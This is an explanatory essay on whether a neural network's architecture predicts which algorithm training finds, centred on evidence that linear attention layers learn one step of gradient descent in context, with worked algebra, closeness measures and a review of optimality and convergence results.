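# Does a Network's Architecture Predict Which Algorithm It Learns?

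## What does it mean to say that training finds the algorithms an architecture is close to?

A neural network's architecture fixes which operations the network applies, in what order, and where they use adjustable numbers called weights. People design the architecture, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights, so nobody chooses the algorithm that the finished network runs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, usually have to figure out the algorithm afterwards. If an architecture made some algorithms much more likely than others, they could predict something about the learned algorithm before training began.

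One hypothesis of this kind comes from the comments under a forum post, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*. The post concerns the argument that training might produce AI systems with aims of their own, as evolution did with humans when it selected them for reproduction. The post's author replied that neural networks are unlikely to develop internal optimization algorithms, which are procedures that search through candidates for one that scores well. A commenter then tried to explain why a published experiment seemed to show the opposite. The commenter described self-attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, as "not very far away from being one step in gradient descent", which is an optimization algorithm. On this account, training finds that step fairly easily because the layer doesn't have to learn to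 optimize from scratch, but most other optimization algorithms could still be prohibitively hard to find. The commenter admitted that the reasoning was vague and would not be nearly good enough without the experiment.

The hypothesis combines two claims, that training tends to find algorithms close to the architecture and that it rarely finds distant ones. Either could be true without the other. For example, training might reliably find close algorithms but also find distant ones, given enough data and time. Researchers can test the first claim by looking for the close algorithm inside trained networks. The second is harder to support, because a researcher may fail to find an algorithm for reasons unrelated to distance. Learning it may not have improved performance on the training data, the training run may have been too short, or the researcher may not have known how to recognise it.

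The post contains a longer argument for the negative half, directed at a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. That paper introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself runs an optimization algorithm when it processes an input. It argued that optimizers are simple, compressible algorithms and that training favours such algorithms. But an optimizer is short in an ordinary programming language because the language has syntax for loops. A transformer runs through its layers once per pass, so it has to implement every round of a loop separately, in different weights, and an algorithm that is compact in code can therefore take up many weights in a transformer.

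The author also argued that gradient descent improves each weight on its own and so cannot coordinate many weights into a loop. This seems weaker to me than it did to the author, because gradient descent moves all the weights at once, and a change in one layer alters which changes help in the next.

The author withdrew the whole thesis after discovering the experiment, then returned to it, arguing that one odd variant of gradient descent in a simplified one-layer transformer is weak evidence about loops in general. That is fair, since a single gradient step contains no loop, and the comment and the post can both be right. But both concern a single pass through the network. As another reader pointed out, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning does run in a loop, though the loop is outside the weights.

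### Weights, training and attention

Training usually starts from small random weights. The training program feeds the network examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

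new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

The program repeats this many thousands of times.

An attention layer works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are pieces of text. Each token enters the layer as a list of numbers, eⱼ for the token at position j. The layer holds matrices of weights. The query matrix Q turns eⱼ into a query, roughly a description of what position j is looking for. The key matrix K turns every token eᵢ into a key, a description of what position i has to offer, and the value matrix V turns it into the content that position i will pass on if selected. The layer compares the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, and the layer adds the correspondingly weighted mix of values to the original token:

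new eⱼ = eⱼ + P × Σᵢ (proportion for i) × V eᵢ

P is another weight matrix, which projects the mix back into the token's format. One set of these matrices makes up an attention head, and a layer can have several heads. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as the weights.

The architecture fixes everything about an attention head's computation except the entries of its matrices, which training sets. If Q and K are zero, every score is equal and a softmax head averages over the sequence. With other entries, it can fetch one particular item.

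Transformers can also improve their predictions from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. Given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by 4 alone, a suitably trained network will produce something near 12. This is called in-context learning, and some algorithm inside the network has to do it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) set the weights of a linear attention layer by hand so that it performs exactly one gradient step on the example pairs, and found that trained layers matched this setting. Gradient descent on the weights during training therefore produced a layer that itself applies gradient descent to the examples in its input.

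### Expressing an algorithm and learning it

Constructing an algorithm by setting a network's weights by hand proves that the architecture can express it, but not that training will find it. In a parallel study, Akyürek and colleagues constructed gradient descent from a longer chain of transformer layers, and von Oswald and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether optimization finds weights that match that construction.

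There can be a very wide gap between what an architecture can compute and what it learns in training. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of actual training. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, which often rested on constructions. For example, several of the theories classify parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, as easy. Yet with strings of only eight bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs, where guessing gives about 50%. Small transformers also failed to learn to check whether a graph contains a given edge until they received feedback on every edge instead of only on the final answer. The architecture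 hadn't changed, so the obstacle was the training signal.

When training succeeds, the data alone can't explain which solution it reached. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network with more weights than data points has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training set exactly but give different outputs on other inputs. Which one training finds must depend on something else, which could include the architecture, the optimizer, the size of the starting weights and when training stops. Under the closeness hypothesis, the architecture accounts for most of the selection.

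### What "close" could mean

The most literal reading of "close" is distance in weight space, where a network's weights are the coordinates of a single point. An algorithm is close if at least one setting of the weights that runs it lies near the point where training starts. Many settings can run the same algorithm, so a sensible measure uses the nearest one. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the algorithm needs ab = 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) do the same thing, but the first is about 1.4 from zero and the second is about 10. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, instead start a network at the exact setting for a known algorithm and limit how far further training can move the weights, so that the old interpretation still roughly applies.

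A second measure is the number of units, such as heads, neurons or logic gates, that the algorithm uses. This number is related to weight size. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) shows how for residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. When a function needs circuits that grow quickly as the required precision rises, a weighted sum of the network's absolute weights approximately tracks the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function to that precision. Keeping this sum low then amounts to keeping the circuit small, within a power of 2 of the optimum.

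Measuring program length requires choosing a language, and the forum post's point about loops shows why the choice matters. Theorists have designed languages whose basic instructions match what a transformer does easily. In one of them, C-RASP, the only instruction that moves information between positions counts how many earlier positions satisfy some condition. An attention head can do this by averaging over all earlier positions. Deciding whether ones outnumber zeros takes a very short C-RASP program, but looking up an item by its key can take a very long one. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for one family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, the length of the shortest program grows at least as fast as 2ᵐ/m, which is above 52,000 at m = 20. A single softmax head can do the same tasks with a width proportional to m. So an algorithm that one attention head can carry out may still need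 a very long program in a language designed to describe transformers.

One can also ask what share of weight space an algorithm takes up, and estimate it by drawing weights at random many times and recording how often the network computes a given function. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) recounts that Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated such shares among networks that fit the training data perfectly, and that the estimates correlated well with how often ordinary training found each function. However, this measure applies to functions, meaning input-output behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers. It is also unclear how the measure relates to program length. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the bias in weight space favours all short programs.

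The remaining measure, algorithmic alignment, compares the parts of a network with the subroutines of an algorithm. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines it for a network with n trainable modules. The definition assigns each module a function, chosen so that the network carries out the algorithm when the functions replace the modules. Each module would need a certain number of examples to learn its function, and the network aligns with the algorithm at level M if n times the largest of these numbers is at most M. A small M means good alignment, so one subroutine that takes many examples to learn is enough to make alignment poor.

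Their main example is finding shortest paths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this in rounds:

distance to u in round k = the minimum, over all v, of (distance to v in round k − 1) + (cost from v to u)

A graph neural network also works in rounds. In each round, every node is updated by applying a small learned function to its neighbours and combining the results. The loops over rounds and neighbours are built into the architecture, so the network only has to learn the simple update. A multi-layer perceptron, which is a stack of fully connected layers without these loops, would have to learn them as well.

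Xu and colleagues prove that a perceptron can represent anything a graph network of this type can, so any difference between them must come from learning. They tuned every model until it fitted its training set perfectly, then tested it on new cases. On one task, finding the difference in value between the most and least valuable of several treasures, the perceptron scored 9%. Deep Sets, an architecture that processes each object separately and adds up the results, scored 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value beforehand, the perceptron scored perfectly, because the task then required only subtracting one number from another. On a task about the furthest pair of objects, which requires comparing objects with each other, Deep Sets fell to 21% while graph networks stayed above 90%.

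The theory behind these results is narrower than the experiments. The proof that better alignment reduces the number of examples needed assumes that the modules train one after another, each with correct intermediate answers, which nobody has in practice. The experiments measured accuracy, so they give good reason to think that alignment helps a network learn a task, but they don't establish that the trained graph network runs Bellman-Ford. Zhang and colleagues use the term "algorithmic alignment gap" for cases where an architecture matches an algorithm but its weights, after ordinary training, bear no clear relation to it.

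### When the measures disagree

Two of these measures can give different orderings even for a network with two inputs. Suppose the network predicts c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, with inputs (2, 1) and correct answer 2. Any coefficients with 2c₁ + c₂ = 2 fit perfectly, including (0.8, 0.4), which uses both inputs, and (1, 0), which ignores the second. The first pair is closer by distance from zero (about 0.89, against 1), but the second is closer by number of inputs used (one, against two). The choice between them affects predictions on new data. For the input (0, 1), the first pair predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0.

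*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyzes training in a model of this type, where each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. Its result implies that, with the same architecture and data, very large starting weights lead to the blend and very small ones lead to (1, 0). Distance from zero also depends on which weights are measured. The blend is closer to zero when distance is measured in the coefficients, but (1, 0) is closer when it is measured in the weights that training adjusts. In those weights, the nearest setting for (1, 0) has length 1 and the nearest for the blend has length about 1.10. Anyone who forecasts from weight distance therefore has to specify which weights they are measuring and from what starting point.

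The same problem arises with larger networks. One theory that Altabaa and colleagues tested models attention as selecting a single position. It classifies lookup by position as easy and majority (deciding whether ones outnumber zeros) as hard. C-RASP classifies majority as easy and lookup as hard, although its classification of lookup depends on an unproved conjecture. Small transformers learned both tasks.

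### What would count as a forecast

With this many measures available, someone can nearly always find one by which the algorithm a network learned was close to its architecture from the start. To test the hypothesis, researchers therefore need to predict, before training, which algorithm the network will run, and to state the measure of closeness behind the prediction. They can then check the prediction against the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes along the way). The same architecture must also be able to express another algorithm that would do about as well on the training data and that researchers could tell apart from the predicted one.

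If the algorithm an architecture is close to is also the only good solution, correctly predicting that training will find it is weak evidence that closeness matters, since training may have found it because it was good. Graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path joins two nodes, has more than one algorithm that training can find. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found that a transformer may learn either an exact algorithm or a rough rule based on how many connections each node has, depending on the training graphs. A prediction that it would learn the exact algorithm could therefore have been wrong.

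A theory can also correctly predict success or failure for the wrong reason. Several theories correctly classify parity as hard on the ground that transformers can't express it, but Altabaa and colleagues think the real barrier is optimization, because the networks couldn't even fit their training data. The shortest-path experiment raises a related problem. Xu and colleagues correctly predicted that graph networks with enough rounds would do well. But Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds on these problems, and networks with four scored 94%, against 95% with seven. The explanation is that four rounds suffice for an optimized version of Bellman-Ford. That may well be correct, but the original prediction covered a family of algorithms, and the specific one was identified only from the result.

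Plenty of evidence suggests that architecture has some effect on which algorithm a network learns. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, trained on tasks that involve remembering arbitrary sequences. Ordinary recurrent networks learned to hold items in separate slots, while those with an added external memory learned something like path integration, which animals use to keep track of their position. Researchers identified both mechanisms only after training, though, and the article calls for theory that goes beyond post-hoc interpretation. In practice, choosing an architecture for a given dataset is also largely trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026).

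The linear attention result is a better candidate than most of these. Von Oswald and colleagues give explicit weights and then compare trained layers with them, which provides a definite mechanism to check. It is less clear whether a single linear attention layer trained only on linear regression could have learned any other useful algorithm.

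## Why is one step of gradient descent so close to a linear attention layer?

One gradient step on a linear model and one pass through a linear attention layer both compute a weighted sum over the examples, and with the right weights the two sums are equal. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and relies on the inner product, the multiply-and-add operation that attention uses to compare a query with a key.

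### The gradient step as a sum over examples

Suppose the context holds N examples, each with an input xᵢ, which may be a list of numbers, and a correct answer yᵢ, which is a single number. A linear model with weights w predicts w · x, where the dot is the inner product. Its squared loss on the examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the gradient of this loss is

gradient = (1/N) × Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

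If w starts at zero, the model predicts zero for everything and the bracket is just −yᵢ. A step with learning rate η, which is the step size, then gives

w₁ = (η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

and the updated model's prediction for a new input is

w₁ · x_query = (η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

So each example contributes its own answer, multiplied by the inner product of its input with the query.

Starting with the weights at zero makes the first step simple, because the error on example i is just −yᵢ. An attention layer computes each token's key and value from that token alone, and it can supply this error because yᵢ is already in the token. In a second step, the error would be w₁ · xᵢ − yᵢ. Because w₁ depends on every example in the context, the layer can't supply that error in a single pass.

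### The weights that compute it

Proposition 1 in the paper by von Oswald and colleagues gives the weights. Each example becomes one token, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query becomes (x_query, 0), with a zero where the answer should go. A linear attention layer with one head computes

new eⱼ = eⱼ + P × Σᵢ (V eᵢ) × (K eᵢ · Q eⱼ)

Every token has an x part and a y part, so each matrix splits into four blocks. In the table, "x to y" means the block that takes the x part of a token and adds to the y part of the result.

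| Matrix | x to x | y to x | x to y | y to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (key) | identity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q (query) | identity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V (value) | 0 | 0 | W₀ | −identity |
| P (projection) | (η/N) × identity | 0 | 0 | (η/N) × identity |

An identity block copies its input unchanged. W₀ holds the starting weights of the linear model, so it is zero here.

The terms now match one by one. The key of example i is (xᵢ, 0) and the query is (x_query, 0), so the score is xᵢ · x_query. The value is (0, −yᵢ). The layer multiplies each value by its score and adds them up, and P multiplies the total by η/N. The y part of the query token therefore changes from 0 to

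−(η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

which is the gradient-descent prediction with its sign reversed. A final read-out multiplies it by −1.

The minus sign is there because the layer also updates the context tokens. It subtracts the updated model's prediction for xᵢ from each yᵢ, and a further layer could then fit the remaining error. A single layer doesn't need the minus sign. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) gives a version without it, in which the only nonzero entry of V is the learning rate.

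Most of the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues use inputs with ten entries and one output, so each of the four matrices is 11 by 11, for a total of 484 entries. The construction makes only 32 of them nonzero. Ten of those have no effect, because they are in the part of P that scales the x part of the values, which is always zero. The other 22 are each 1, −1 or η/N.

The setting isn't unique either. Only the products of P with V and of K with Q affect the output, so doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

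Mahankali and colleagues write the linear attention layer's output for arbitrary weights, and multiplying it out leaves sums of only three kinds of term: products of two x entries, products of an x entry with y, and y squared. If the tasks are linear and every rule w is as likely as its opposite, −w, then swapping w for −w reverses the correct answer but leaves the sums of x-with-x products and of squared y unchanged, so including those sums can only add error. That leaves Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, multiplied by some fixed matrix, which is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) uses this kind of reduction: under simplifying assumptions, all the layer's weights act through one square matrix with as many rows as the input has entries. Plain gradient descent is the case where that matrix is a multiple of the identity.

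On these tasks, then, the layer can do little else that is useful besides some form of gradient step, so correctly predicting that it will learn one is weak evidence for the closeness hypothesis.

### One learning rate for every context

Suppose the context is (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the learning rate is 0.4. The rule behind the examples is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. Here η/N is 0.2, and gradient descent gives

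w₁ = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 0.2 × 10 = 2

which predicts 2 × 3 = 6. In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 2, so their scores against the query are 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is −6 − 24 = −30, P reduces it to −6, and the read-out turns it into 6.

Now keep the same weights but make the context (1, 2) and (1, 2). The rule is still y = 2x, but

w₁ = 0.2 × (2×1 + 2×1) = 0.8

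and the prediction is 2.4. The step was exactly right for one context and covers only 40% of the distance in the other.

The ideal rate depends on the inputs. With one input variable and no noise, it is 1 divided by the mean of the squared inputs, or 0.4 in the first context and 1 in the second. The layer can't compute this rate for each context because that requires division, and the layer only multiplies and adds. Mahankali and colleagues make the same point about ridge regression, which fits a line but shrinks the weights to allow for noise, and is the best possible predictor for their data. It requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which is a much more complicated function than the layer can express.

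The layer therefore has to use one learning rate for all contexts. Mahankali and colleagues derive the best one as a ratio of two averages over tasks. The numerator averages the inner product of the ridge solution with Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and the denominator averages the squared length of Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. If the two contexts above were equally common, the ratio would be (2×10 + 2×4) / (10² + 4²), or about 0.24, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.48. The layer would then predict about 7.2 and 2.9, overshooting in one context and undershooting in the other, but its average squared error would be lower than before.

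A compromise learning rate like this works well only on tasks like those it was tuned for. If we multiply every number in the first example by ten, the context becomes (10, 20) and (20, 40), and the query becomes 30. The correct answer is 60, but the layer with learning rate 0.4 predicts 6,000. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned their reference gradient step on 10,000 tasks with inputs between −1 and 1, and its loss also rose quickly when the inputs covered a wider range.

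### The same algebra before transformers

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the underlying result to 1964 work by Aizerman and colleagues on the perceptron, an early neural network. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training example adds an outer product to the layer's weight matrix, which is a table of every entry of the error signal multiplied by every entry of the input. Applying the sum of these outer products to a new input gives the same output as taking the dot product of that input with each training input, then adding up the error signals weighted by those dot products. This is linear attention over the training set, and the layer's full output also includes the contribution of the starting weights. The equivalence holds for any number of steps, although later error signals depend on earlier ones.

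A second line of work arrived at the same operation through memory. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described a slow network, trained by gradient descent, that changes the weights of a fast network at every time step. These weights act as short-term memory. In one experiment, the system learned to remember which of three slots held a parked car. Giving the slow network a separate output for every fast weight would require a great many outputs, so Schmidhuber also proposed computing each weight change as a product of two outputs, one for each end of the connection. His 1992 paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* presents the same approach as an alternative to recurrent networks.

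Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that attention without softmax is a system of this kind. The proof only moves a pair of brackets. Instead of comparing the query with each stored key, one can add the outer product of each value and key to a running matrix, then multiply that matrix by the query:

fast weights after token i = fast weights before + (value i) ⊗ (key i)

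where ⊗ is the outer product. In the worked example the matrix has one nonzero entry. Leaving aside the minus sign, that entry is 2 after the first token and 10 after the second, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives 2, the weight that gradient descent found. So the weights of the linear model really do exist inside the computation, up to a fixed factor, and the layer rebuilds them for every new context.

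The additive update in plain linear attention is a step of gradient descent, but it matches a step on squared error only when the fast weights are zero. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) lists the loss that each kind of fast-weight update lowers. For the additive update, the loss is minus the inner product of the value with the fast network's output for the key. This loss has no minimum, since larger weights can always lower it further. Schlag and colleagues proposed a different update, the delta rule, which first subtracts the fast network's current output for the key from the value and so follows the gradient of the squared error at every token.

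In this loose sense, every linear attention layer takes a gradient step, whatever its weights, with keys as inputs and values as labels. Proposition 1 is stronger because its keys and values are the task's actual inputs and answers, with the sign of the answers reversed.

The equivalence also works in reverse. *Vision-TTT* (2026) proves that if a layer trains a small linear inner model on the layer's input, one batch gradient step from zero with a learning rate of one half gives exactly the output of linear attention. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) extends this to inner models with nonlinear layers, as long as the last layer is linear, although the values then depend on the inner model's current errors. The first gradient step on a linear model requires only weighted summation, which attention layers are "naturally good at" (*From Approximation to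 Emergence*, 2026).

### What the match depends on

**The linear layer has no softmax.** Softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 in the worked example into proportions of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer would average the answers 2 and 4 to get about 3.9. A larger P could scale up this average, but it would still be a different function of the context from the sum that gradient descent needs. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (Ren and Liu, 2023) shows that a softmax layer's output also equals one gradient step, on a model that first transforms its inputs and has a loss other than squared error. But this is true of any softmax layer, so it doesn't help identify which algorithm a layer has learned.

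The two formulas agree whatever rule produced the answers, but the step is only useful if a linear model can fit those answers. If the rule were y = x², the context would be (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the same layer would predict 5.4 for the query 3 instead of the correct 9. The model also has no constant term, so it can only fit lines through the origin.

W₀ is the starting weights of the linear model inside the layer. If W₀ is zero, the query token's value is also zero, so it makes no difference whether the layer includes that token in its sum. Otherwise, the construction has to leave the query token out of the sum and start that token's y part at −W₀ x_query. Von Oswald and colleagues report that W₀ was approximately zero in their experiments when the attention weights started small.

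P contains η/N, so the layer's weights fit only one context length, N. If the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) each appear twice in the context, the same layer's sum doubles and it predicts 12 instead of 6.

Each term in the sum contains the product of yᵢ and its own xᵢ. A linear attention layer can form this product when xᵢ and yᵢ share a token, because the key and the value both come from that token. If inputs and answers arrive as separate tokens, as they would in ordinary text, an earlier layer has to join them first. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses separate tokens and standard softmax layers. It builds a gradient step on a single example from four operations (moving, multiplying, dividing, and scaling and adding), each of which takes a full transformer layer. The step therefore takes more than one layer, though the number doesn't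 grow with the size of the input. Closeness to gradient descent thus depends on the input format as well as the network, and a forecast based on it has to specify both.

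## Does training find the gradient step because it is close or because it is best?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear tasks and compared the result with the weights they had set by hand. For each task they drew a new rule, ten example inputs and a query. Every input had ten entries between −1 and 1, and the answers contained no noise. Training started with weights very close to zero and used 2,048 new tasks at each step.

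Ten exact examples are enough to recover a ten-entry rule by solving ten equations. But on these tasks, a gradient step removes only about half of the expected squared error, even with the best learning rate. The trained layer ended up with the same loss as the gradient step.

Two different algorithms can have the same loss, so the researchers also compared the predictions of the trained and hand-set layers on 10,000 new tasks. Each layer's prediction is linear in the query, so the amount it changes with each entry of the query gives the weights of the linear model that the layer has in effect fitted to the context. The two layers had almost identical predictions and weights.

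They also compared the attention weights, after rescaling the trained products of K with Q and of P with V to a common scale. The rescaled matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets entry by entry gave a layer with the same loss as either. This is a demanding check because averaging the weights of two different mechanisms usually doesn't produce a working layer.

The trained layer also matched the gradient step outside the training range. When the researchers widened the range of the inputs, enlarged the rules or drew the inputs from other distributions, the loss of both rose together. They also applied each layer repeatedly to its own output, although both had been tuned for a single step. Both diverged quickly, but when the researchers shrank each update to 75% of its size, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 rounds. If the trained layer had matched the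 gradient step's answers only on familiar tasks, it would probably not have failed under the same conditions.

### The best that one layer can do

The trained layer runs a gradient step, perhaps only because no better algorithm is available to it. In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues suggest that a gradient step is the best update a single layer of this kind can make, and three groups proved versions of this claim in 2023.

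Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out a setting of the layer's weights with the lowest possible expected loss. They assumed Gaussian inputs, which may vary more in some directions than in others, and rules drawn from a standard Gaussian, with no noise in the answers. The optimal layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, with a separate learning rate for each direction:

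rate for direction i = 1 / [ (1 + 1/n) × λᵢ + (1/n) × Σₖ λₖ ]

where n is the number of examples and λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in direction i. With two directions of variance 4 and 1 and ten examples, the rates are about 0.20 and 0.63. With unlimited examples they would be 0.25 and 1, which is simply one divided by the variance. The second term in the formula makes the steps more cautious when examples are few.

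Mahankali and colleagues allowed noise in the answers and proved the stronger result that, for standard Gaussian inputs and rules, every setting of the layer's weights with the lowest loss implements a plain gradient step. They first show that the loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the model the layer effectively fits and the ridge regression solution, which the layer can't express. They then show that replacing the ridge solution with the result of one gradient step changes the loss only by a constant that doesn't depend on the layer's weights. The layer can match this new target exactly, so every optimal setting must match it.

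Neither result shows that training reaches the optimal weights. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that Ahn and colleagues characterized these weights without proving that training converges to them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved convergence in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps on an unlimited supply of tasks. The loss has a complicated shape on which training could in principle get stuck, but they showed that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that the learned gradient step has the same learning rates Ahn and colleagues had derived. The proof requires the weights to start at a scale below a stated bound, with many of them exactly zero.

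| Result | Inputs | Rules | Noise | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Gaussian, any covariance | Standard Gaussian | None | A preconditioned step has the lowest loss |
| Mahankali and colleagues, first theorem | Standard Gaussian | Standard Gaussian | Gaussian | Every lowest-loss setting is a plain step |
| Mahankali and colleagues, second theorem | Gaussian, covariance Σ | Gaussian, covariance Σ⁻¹ | Gaussian | Every lowest-loss setting is a step preconditioned by Σ⁻¹ |
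| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | Gaussian, any positive definite covariance | Standard Gaussian | None | Training from the special start reaches the lowest loss |

Covariance describes how much the entries vary and how far they vary together. The experiment by von Oswald and colleagues used uniform inputs, which none of these theorems covers, but the trained layer behaved as one would expect from them.

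### Nothing else to find

The special start matters more than it might seem. With ten-entry inputs, and with K and Q merged into one matrix and P and V into another, only 121 numbers affect the prediction. They are a 10-by-10 matrix U, a single number v, and two lists of ten numbers, p and a. The lists bring in the other sums over the context: p adds products of one x entry with another, and a adds squared answers. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett start p and a at zero. The prediction is then

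v × βᵀ U x_query, where β = (1/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

β is the direction of the first gradient step from zero, so this is a preconditioned gradient step for any v and U. Even the untrained layer computes one, with a random preconditioner.

The entries that start at zero also stay there. Every rule is as likely as its opposite, so the effects of a small change in p or a cancel out on average and the gradient for those entries is zero. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses the same property to make its analysis of training tractable. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that the layer doesn't need these weights to reach the lowest loss. The starting point therefore fixes the algorithm, and training selects only the preconditioner. A theorem with this starting point can't show whether training favors gradient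 descent over other algorithms.

The experiment is a little more informative, because von Oswald and colleagues started all the weights at small random values, so training had to remove the influence of the weights that could have brought in the other sums. But on tasks with this symmetry the other sums can only add error, so an optimizer that was not biased toward nearby algorithms would have removed them too.

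The two explanations could predict different results in one variation of the experiment. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained layers on fixed sets of 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tasks instead of drawing new tasks at every step. With very few tasks the trained layer failed to match gradient descent, and with more than 2,048 the match was almost perfect. They regard the small number of tasks needed as a sign of a strong bias towards gradient descent. To me, the failures seem to suggest instead that training finds the gradient step because it is best. A layer with 121 relevant numbers can come close to fitting 128 answers by exploiting accidents of those particular tasks. The gradient step is then no longer the setting with the lowest training loss, and training didn't stop at it, even though it was as close to the architecture as in every other run.

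### When the task calls for something else

One version of the theorems looks more favourable to the closeness hypothesis. Mahankali and colleagues also considered answers produced by nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights. They assumed standard Gaussian inputs and a family of functions in which rotating the inputs or reversing the sign of the output gives an equally likely function. A linear model is the wrong model for such a task, yet the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model. This could be read as evidence that the architecture favours gradient descent even when the data doesn't.

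But this theorem is also about the lowest loss and doesn't address training. Mahankali and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture, which keeps the layer from using more complex structure in the answers. Whatever the context contains, the layer's prediction must be a linear function of the query. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) proves that even a stack of such layers can't beat the best linear predictor on a nonlinear target.

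The theorem can count a layer as performing one step of gradient descent even when the layer learns nothing from its examples. Suppose every task is either y = |x|² or y = −|x|², with equal probability, where |x|² is the sum of the squared entries of x. This family meets the theorem's assumptions, and one noiseless example is enough to tell which function applies. But |x|² has no linear relation to x when the inputs are Gaussian, so the best learning rate is zero and the best layer predicts zero every time.

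Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found a similar limit on linear tasks when they let the input variances differ between contexts, so that no single preconditioner suited every context. Training still reached the lowest loss the layer could achieve, but when the variances came from an exponential distribution and the contexts were very long, the layer's average prediction was a third of the correct answer. Here too, the layer learned a gradient step because it can't express anything better, even though the task needs more than a gradient step.

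If the limit on what the layer can express is responsible, relaxing it should change the optimum. Two papers show this by adding a component to the layer:

- Sun and colleagues put a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, before the attention layer. It multiplies pairs of input entries together, so that a quadratic function of the inputs becomes a linear function of the products. A gradient step on the products can then fit quadratic tasks. With ten-entry inputs, their construction needs 66 features per token.
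- Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, studied linear tasks whose rules share a nonzero average. The sensible starting guess is that average, but linear attention alone has no way to store it exactly and pays for this with extra error. Adding a linear feed-forward layer removes the extra error, and every optimal setting then amounts to a gradient step from a learned starting point.

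In both cases the best algorithm is still a form of gradient descent. This partly supports the idea that attention layers are suited to gradient descent, but it doesn't show whether training finds the gradient step because it is close or because it is best, since the best algorithm and the one suited to the architecture have changed together.

### The same task in other architectures

Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the task and change the network. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) did this with recurrent networks in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*. Their main model is a gated linear network whose memory is a running sum and whose gates multiply signals entry by entry. It has no attention layer, but they proved that it can reproduce one. In general, this takes a number of weights that grows with the fourth power of the token size, whereas attention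 needs only three times the square.

Trained on linear regression with twelve examples, this network learned the same gradient step. Its loss was 0.0945, against 0.0947 for the best single step, and the coefficients of its computation, written as a polynomial, almost matched those of the step. Measured by the number of weights, gradient descent is further from this network than from linear attention, but training still found it. This favours the explanation that training finds the step because it is best. However, the gates supply exactly the multiplications that a gradient step needs, so the network might count as close by another measure.

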